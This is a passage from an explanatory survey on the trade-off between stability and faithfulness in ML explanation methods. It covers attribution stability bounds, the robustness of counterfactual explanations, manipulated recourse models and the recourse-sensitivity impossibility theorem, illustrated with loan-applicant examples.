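times as much. Raising the temperature shrinks only the last term. If L_f and L_g are 1 and D is 2, the limit is 2.33 at τ = 3 and never falls below 2.

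The proof assumes that the gradient changes gradually, which is not true of networks with ReLU units. For ReLU networks, Myana and colleagues apply the result to a slightly smoothed version of the network. The closer this version is to the real network, the larger L_g can become, so the limit gives little assurance about the real network.

They tested ERIG with τ = 3 on several image classifiers. The table shows the results for ResNet101. IDGI is an earlier method that divides each change in proportion to the squared gradients. The insertion score measures how fast the model's confidence rises as pixels reappear in order of importance, and a higher score is better.

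| Explainer | Stability ratio | Relative input stability | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0307 | 30.3 | 0.395 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.0062 | 102.3 | 0.183 |
| IDGI | 0.0004 | 18.7 | 0.492 |
| ERIG | 0.0000038 | 1.1 | 0.489 |

ERIG's stability ratio is about 8,000 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients, but its relative input stability, which adjusts for the size of the attributions, is only about 28 times lower. Much of the difference in the stability ratio therefore comes from the size of ERIG's attributions. When thousands of pixels get nearly equal shares, every attribution is tiny, and so are the differences between them. Across six classifiers, ERIG's relative input stability was 1.4 to 13 times lower than that of the next-best method.

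The insertion score suggests that ERIG still ranks the pixels well. But when the shares are nearly equal, a tiny change can change the ranking, and neither stability measure would show it. ERIG takes about 25% longer per step than Integrated Gradients, while SmoothGrad needs a new set of gradients for each noisy copy, and these tests used 50 copies.

### When does stability cost faithfulness?

An explainer can't be both exact and stable where the correct explanation itself changes abruptly. Suppose the correct explanations for two people differ by J, and the people are a distance d apart. If an explainer is L-stable, its explanations for them differ by at most L · d, so at least one of them must be off by at least

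(J − L · d) / 2.

For the two applicants with opposite gradients, J is 2.83 and d is 0.0141. With an L of 11.3, at least one attribution must differ from its gradient by 1.33 or more, although the gradients are only 1.41 long. SmoothGrad's error is 1.33 for both applicants, so no other explainer with the same L could make the larger of the two errors smaller.

For a linear model, J is zero and explanations can be stable without losing accuracy. Where instability comes from random sampling, more stable explanations can even be more accurate, as LINEX's were on the Iris data. Smoothing is therefore most harmful near sharp changes in the model, where a correct explanation may matter most to the people affected.

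Myana and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments on images. SmoothGrad had a lower stability ratio than Integrated Gradients for all six classifiers, but did worse on all three of their faithfulness tests for each classifier. The two methods differ in more than smoothing, so smoothing may not account for the whole gap.

Retraining avoids the conflict by making the correct explanations themselves more stable, but it can also change the model's decisions. On MNIST, the strongest penalty for self-explaining networks led to about 41 more errors per 10,000 digits, and in lending, some applicants might get a different decision. Only whoever controls the model can retrain it. An auditor explaining why an existing model refused Anna a loan cannot replace it with a smoother one. The auditor could smooth the explanation instead, but that doesn't ensure that it points her towards a change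 that would get her the loan.

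## Can similar people get similar advice that also works?

For some models, similar people can get similar advice that also works, but for others this is provably impossible. A counterfactual explanation always works on the current model, but two near-identical applicants may get very different ones. Smoothed attributions change little between similar applicants but may not point towards approval.

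### How far counterfactuals move when the input changes

In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) add random noise to a person's features, find the counterfactual for the altered features and compare it with the counterfactual for the original features. They define *local instability* as the average distance between the two counterfactuals. Unlike the stability ratio, this measure does not account for the distance between the inputs.

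They prove that if a neighbour is at most ε away from Anna, the closest counterfactuals for the two of them are at most

2ε + 2 · (distance from Anna to her counterfactual)

apart. As the neighbour gets closer, ε shrinks to zero but the other term stays, which leaves room for completely opposite advice.

For a linear model, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of d features. The closest counterfactual lies straight across the decision boundary, so noise in that direction doesn't affect it, while noise in the other d − 1 directions moves it as far as it moves the input. The average squared distance is therefore d − 1 between the counterfactuals and d between the inputs. The counterfactuals are slightly closer together than the people are, and the stability ratio never exceeds 1. Artelt and colleagues see the growth in the distance between counterfactuals as a "curse of dimensionality",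 but the distance between the inputs also grows with d.

Their experiments show much the same. The table gives the range of median distances for three kinds of classifier, where distance is the total change across all features. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 shifts each feature by about 0.80 on average, which gives the figures in the second column.

| Dataset | Shift in the input | Closest counterfactuals | Plausible counterfactuals |
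|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13 features) | 10.4 | 9.3–10.2 | 1.7–2.4 |
| Breast cancer (30 features) | 23.9 | 23.3–24.1 | 21.4–23.1 |
| Handwritten digits (64 features) | 51.1 | 53.7–57.7 | 48.8–49.5 |

The closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the inputs did, so these figures are not evidence of sudden jumps. A plausible counterfactual must also lie where records with the desired outcome are common. This requirement pulls neighbouring people's targets towards the same area, especially on the wine data, but it can never bring a target closer to the person. Artelt and colleagues recommend plausible counterfactuals and treat higher instability as greater unfairness between individuals. By that standard, a linear model becomes less fair with every added feature, although its advice to two applicants never differs more than the applicants themselves do.

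### A model that hides cheap recourse

Differences can be much larger when a downhill search gets stuck far from the closest counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to exploit this.

They trained each network together with a small, fixed shift in the features. The training rewarded accurate predictions and recourse that required similar amounts of change from a protected group and everyone else. It also rewarded recourse that required much less change from everyone else once someone added the shift. In their loan example, changing a man's age by half a year lets the search find recourse that requires much less change. An auditor who runs the usual search sees that men and women need to change by similar amounts, but the bank can add the shift for men so that they get the easier recourse.

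The effect was strongest on a dataset about crime in American communities, which has 99 numerical features. The protected group was majority-Black communities, and the desired outcome was a prediction of low violent crime. The table shows average recourse costs.

| Search method | Protected group | Other communities | Others, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
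| Version that changes fewer features | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| Search guided by typical examples | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

With Wachter and colleagues' search, the shift reduced the change required for recourse by a factor of 20, although the shift itself totaled only 0.80 standard deviations across all 99 features. A community's two counterfactuals were at least 33.5 apart on average, roughly 40 times the size of the shift. This ratio is approximate because the measure of change used for recourse weights the features differently. The manipulation worked imperfectly with DiCE, where recourse required visibly larger changes for the protected group. The manipulated networks were 77.9% to 81.1% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network.

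Slack and colleagues measured the easier recourse from each community's original features. The same option was therefore available without the shift, and an exact search would have found it or something closer. The search caused the problem, so a better search is a remedy. Starting the search from a randomly altered point reduced the advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times, although the network trained against this search was only 75.3% accurate. Using a network with a quarter of the parameters also helped, but lowered accuracy from about 80% to 72%. Mishra and colleagues regard detecting such hidden unfairness as an open problem for auditors.

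### Recourse sensitivity

For some models, even an exact search cannot remove every jump between explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that any explanation method that gives working advice for these models must change its explanation abruptly between some similar people.

They call an explainer *recourse sensitive* if its attribution points in a direction that can lead the person to a good enough outcome, whenever one is within reach. The reach δ is the furthest a person can change their features, which is limited because hardly anyone can, for example, double their income in a year. The threshold τ is the smallest benefit that satisfies the person. A good enough outcome could be a score above the cut-off or a rise of at least τ in the score. The definition can also rule out changes to features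 people can't control, such as age.

Fokkema and colleagues deliberately made the definition lenient, because proving that nothing can satisfy a lenient definition is a stronger result. If several directions work, the attribution may point in any of them, and its length doesn't matter. Counterfactual explanations count too, because the change from a person's features to the target is, like an attribution, a list of one number per feature.

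If no change within a person's reach is good enough, any attribution is allowed. This exemption can cover many people. In nine tests on three datasets, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found that between 0.2% and 53.1% of refused people had no recourse under any explanation. It also found that standard attributions can highlight features that don't help people get approved.

Fokkema and colleagues require only continuity for stability. Every L-stable explainer is continuous, so no finite L works around a point where the explanation jumps.

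Their theorem holds for any reach above zero and, under mild conditions, for any measure of benefit that depends only on the scores before and after the change. In each of these cases, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

### The proof for f(x) = x²

A simple model shows the conflict. Suppose a lender's score is x², where x is the size of the requested loan minus the size the lender likes least. Every applicant can change x by at most δ = 1 and wants to raise the score by at least τ = 0.5.

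1. Moving right by 1 raises the score by (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1. This is at least 0.5 for everyone with x ≥ −0.25. For anyone further left, no shorter move to the right works either.
2. By symmetry, moving left works for everyone with x ≤ 0.25.
3. Both directions therefore work between −0.25 and 0.25. Applicants below −0.25 have to move left, so their attribution must be negative. Applicants above 0.25 have to move right, so theirs must be positive.
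4. A continuous attribution cannot get from negative to positive without passing through zero, so it is zero for someone between −0.25 and 0.25.
5. Zero points in no direction, although that person could succeed in either direction. The attribution is therefore not recourse sensitive.

The same argument works for other values with δ² ≥ τ > 0, where the overlap runs from −(δ² − τ) / 2δ to (δ² − τ) / 2δ. Fokkema and colleagues prove the general theorem using a model shaped like a flat-bottomed valley. For models with more features, they place the valley along a line.

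SmoothGrad, for example, averages the derivative over noisy copies of the input. For a score of x², this average is 2x, the same as the derivative itself. The explanation is therefore continuous, with an L of 2, but the applicant at x = 0 gets an attribution of 0. This tells them nothing about how to raise their score, although moving by 1 in either direction would raise it from 0 to 1.

The failure matters even though SmoothGrad points everyone else in a direction that works. It gives −0.02 to an applicant at −0.01 and 0.02 to one at 0.01, which is opposite advice in similar numbers. Because recourse sensitivity ignores length, an attribution can look stable by becoming tiny where the advice reverses. An explanation that also states how far to move can't shrink this way. To gain 0.5, the two applicants need to move about 0.70 in opposite directions, which gives a stability ratio of about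 70.

Integrated Gradients can fail for many more people. In another example by Fokkema and colleagues, people want to lower a score of exp(−x²), and the method's starting point is 0. The attribution is then negative for everyone except the person at 0. Someone at x = 2 gets −0.98, which seems to tell them to move left, but moving left by 1 would raise their score from 0.02 to 0.37, so they should move right. Part of the problem is that people read the attribution as a direction, whereas Integrated Gradients only divides up the difference in score between the person and the starting point.

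Fokkema and colleagues also tested a model that accepts profile pictures if the person stands out from the background. It scores each picture by the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. Darkening the background would have been enough to get one rejected picture accepted. But LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods each gave the person and the background the same value. Following such an attribution changes the brightness of the whole picture without changing the contrast.

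### The centre of a refused disc

The same conflict can arise with two features. Suppose a bank refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and approves everyone else. The closest counterfactual lies straight outwards from the centre. An applicant at (0.01, 0) should move to (1, 0), and one at (−0.01, 0) should move to (−1, 0). The advised changes differ by 1.98 and the applicants by 0.02, so the stability ratio is 99. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally close, and whichever one is chosen, the advice will differ sharply from the advice given to some nearby applicants.

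The answer depends on the reach. If everyone can move by 2, the bank can tell all applicants to increase the first feature until they are out of the disc. The direction is the same for everyone, but someone just inside the left edge has to cross the entire disc instead of taking a tiny step back. If the reach is more than 1 but less than 2, people at the edge can't get across, and no continuous attribution works for everyone.

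### Where the theorem does not apply

In Starreveld (2025), *Interview met Van Erven*, van Erven sums up the result by saying that no method can both offer recourse and meet a continuity requirement. This is true of a method that has to handle every model, but many individual models allow both. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the closest counterfactual is both recourse sensitive and continuous if the model is continuous and its approved region is convex. L is then at most 1, as with the linear version of ElliCE. The approved region is convex if it is a disc, but not if it surrounds a refused disc.

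The conflict can also disappear because some people have no recourse. With a single feature, a continuous attribution can give working advice if there is a gap between the people it tells to lower the feature and the people it tells to raise it. For the lender that refuses medium-sized loans, such a gap exists when applicants can change their loan size only a little. Those in the middle of the refused range can't reach approval in either direction, so the attribution can pass through zero among them and still give working advice to everyone who could get approved.

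Continuity alone does not guarantee much stability. In one of Fokkema and colleagues' positive examples, people want to double a score that grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Everyone is advised to move outwards by the same amount, and this advice is continuous because nobody is exactly at the centre. But if that amount is 1, people at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are only 0.02 apart and get advice that differs by 2, a stability ratio of 100. The ratio grows without limit as such pairs get closer to the centre.

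### Can a bank avoid the conflict?

A bank might accept jumps if they are rare enough. Fokkema and colleagues point out that the points with more than one closest counterfactual have zero total area, and the disc has only one such point, its centre. But a jump also affects people near it. Suppose refused applicants are spread evenly over the disc and a neighbour is anyone within 0.1. Then 1% of applicants have the centre in their neighbourhood, and their L is at least 19. With one feature and a refused range from −1 to 1, 10% of applicants are this close to the jump. In extreme cases, everyone may be close to a jump.

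Another option is to use only very simple models. A linear model solves the problem, but adding a single squared feature can bring it back, as the x² example shows. Fokkema and colleagues consider this restriction too severe to be workable.

The bank could also explain decisions in terms of more abstract features. If z stands for x², the advice "raise z by 0.5" is the same for everyone and L is zero. For the profile pictures, the advice would be to increase the contrast. But applicants can no longer work out from the explanation whether to ask for a larger or a smaller loan. This approach also requires a feature that people understand and in which the model is linear.

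### Giving each person several options

Finally, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of directions that work. Applicants on either side of the centre could then receive nearly the same set, even if their closest targets lie in opposite directions.

Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, develop a version of this idea. Their "exhaustive" explainer returns every counterfactual that is at most ε further away than the closest one. If Ben is less than ε/2 from Anna, her closest counterfactual is always among his options:

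1. Ben is at most ε/2 further from that counterfactual than Anna is.
2. Anna's closest counterfactual is at most ε/2 further from her than Ben's closest is from him, because she could use his.
3. Her counterfactual is therefore less than ε further from Ben than his own closest one, so it is on his list.

With ε = 0.1, the applicants at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) both receive the entire circle, because each applicant's closest target is 0.99 away and the farthest is only 1.01 away.

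Options can still disappear suddenly. Suppose there is one feature, and applicants are approved at or below −1 and at or above 1. An applicant at 0.04 can choose either side. For an applicant at 0.06, the target at 1 is 0.94 away, so the limit is 1.04, and the target at −1 is excluded because it is 1.06 away. This jump is less serious than the one in the middle, because both applicants still have the target at 1 and the lost option was farther away.

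A list of every option may be infinite, so Leofante and Potyka's practical method returns at most five. It starts with the closest records that the model approves and keeps those that lie in sufficiently different directions from the applicant. It then moves each one towards the applicant until it is close to the decision boundary.

They compared this method with DiCE by adding noise to the input and recalculating the options. To compare two sets of options, they matched each option with the nearest one in the other set and averaged the distances.

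| Dataset | Change in the set: their method | Change in the set: DiCE | Distance from the person: their method | Distance from the person: DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| Air pollution | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Online news | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.47 |

Their method took at most 0.3 seconds per person on average in these tests, while DiCE took more than a minute. Its options changed less than DiCE's, but they were also closer to the person. On the diabetes data, the change was about 17% of the distance between the person and the options for both methods, so the shorter distance may explain why the options changed less there. Both methods return several options, so the comparison does not show that returning several is more stable than returning one.

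Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* that diverse sets can also differ between similar people. They therefore use fixed targets taken from expert knowledge. For example, if the normal range for body mass index is 18.5 to 24.9, people at 40.0 and 40.1 both get a target of 24.9. The method searches for the smallest combinations of such changes that reverse the decision and returns each as an option.

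Fixed targets remove one source of instability, but the combination of features to correct can still change abruptly between similar people. Correcting one feature may be enough for Anna but fall just short for Ben, who then needs to correct two. The method also assumes that unfavourable decisions come from values outside a normal range, so it doesn't suit the lender in the x² example, which favours values at both ends over those in the middle.

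### Later work

Recent methods are designed to balance the two goals. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) train a generator of counterfactuals by trial and error. They reward it for advice that works, stays close to the person and is realistic, and for treating similar individuals and different groups alike. They report that it achieves this equal treatment on three datasets without making the advice worse. Rewards can lead to a good compromise, but they can't guarantee both properties for a model to which the theorem applies.

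Ezzeddine and colleagues give the example of two people with comparable finances, one of whom is told to earn 10,000 more while the other is told to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. They take this difference as a sign of bias, but it need not be one. In the refused disc example, an exact search gives opposite advice to similar people near the centre even if the model contains no information about protected groups.

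Advice can also stop working because too many people follow it. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) prove that when applicants act on their advice and the bank refits its model to the changed data, the advice may become invalid if it involves features that don't cause the outcome. They recommend advice that changes only causal features. Stable advice doesn't prevent this problem, and might make it worse by leading many similar people to make similar changes.

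*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, complete and stable across models that fit the data equally well. This conflict can arise even for a single person whose features never change, so removing the jumps between neighbours would not resolve it.

### Should working advice come first?

Fokkema and colleagues argue that if the purpose is recourse, advice that works should take priority over stability, because two applicants gain nothing from receiving the same useless explanation. The researchers still look for ways to keep explanations as stable as possible.

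The main objection to giving similar people different advice is that it is unfair. Wang and colleagues describe two similar applicants, one of whom needs only a slightly higher salary while the other needs a better degree and a better job. But if the distance to approval differs greatly between near-identical applicants, the search has missed a closer option for one of them, as it did with the models that Slack and colleagues manipulated. This reply is weaker if distance measures effort poorly, since earning more and waiting for a longer credit history may count as the same distance but not be equally hard.

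Wang and colleagues also worry that a person's effort could be wasted if their advice changes while they are acting on it. Suppose the applicant at (0.01, 0) is working towards (1, 0) when a setback moves her to (−0.02, 0). Her closest counterfactual is now (−1, 0). Her old target is 1.02 away, only slightly further than the new one at 0.98, and it still works as long as the model stays the same, so the bank can let her keep it. A new applicant with the same features would then get different advice, unless the bank offers each of them both targets.

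The case for putting recourse first is much weaker when nobody intends to act on the explanation. An auditor who wants to know how the model generally treats people like Anna may prefer a stable attribution, even if it is zero for someone who could have got the loan.
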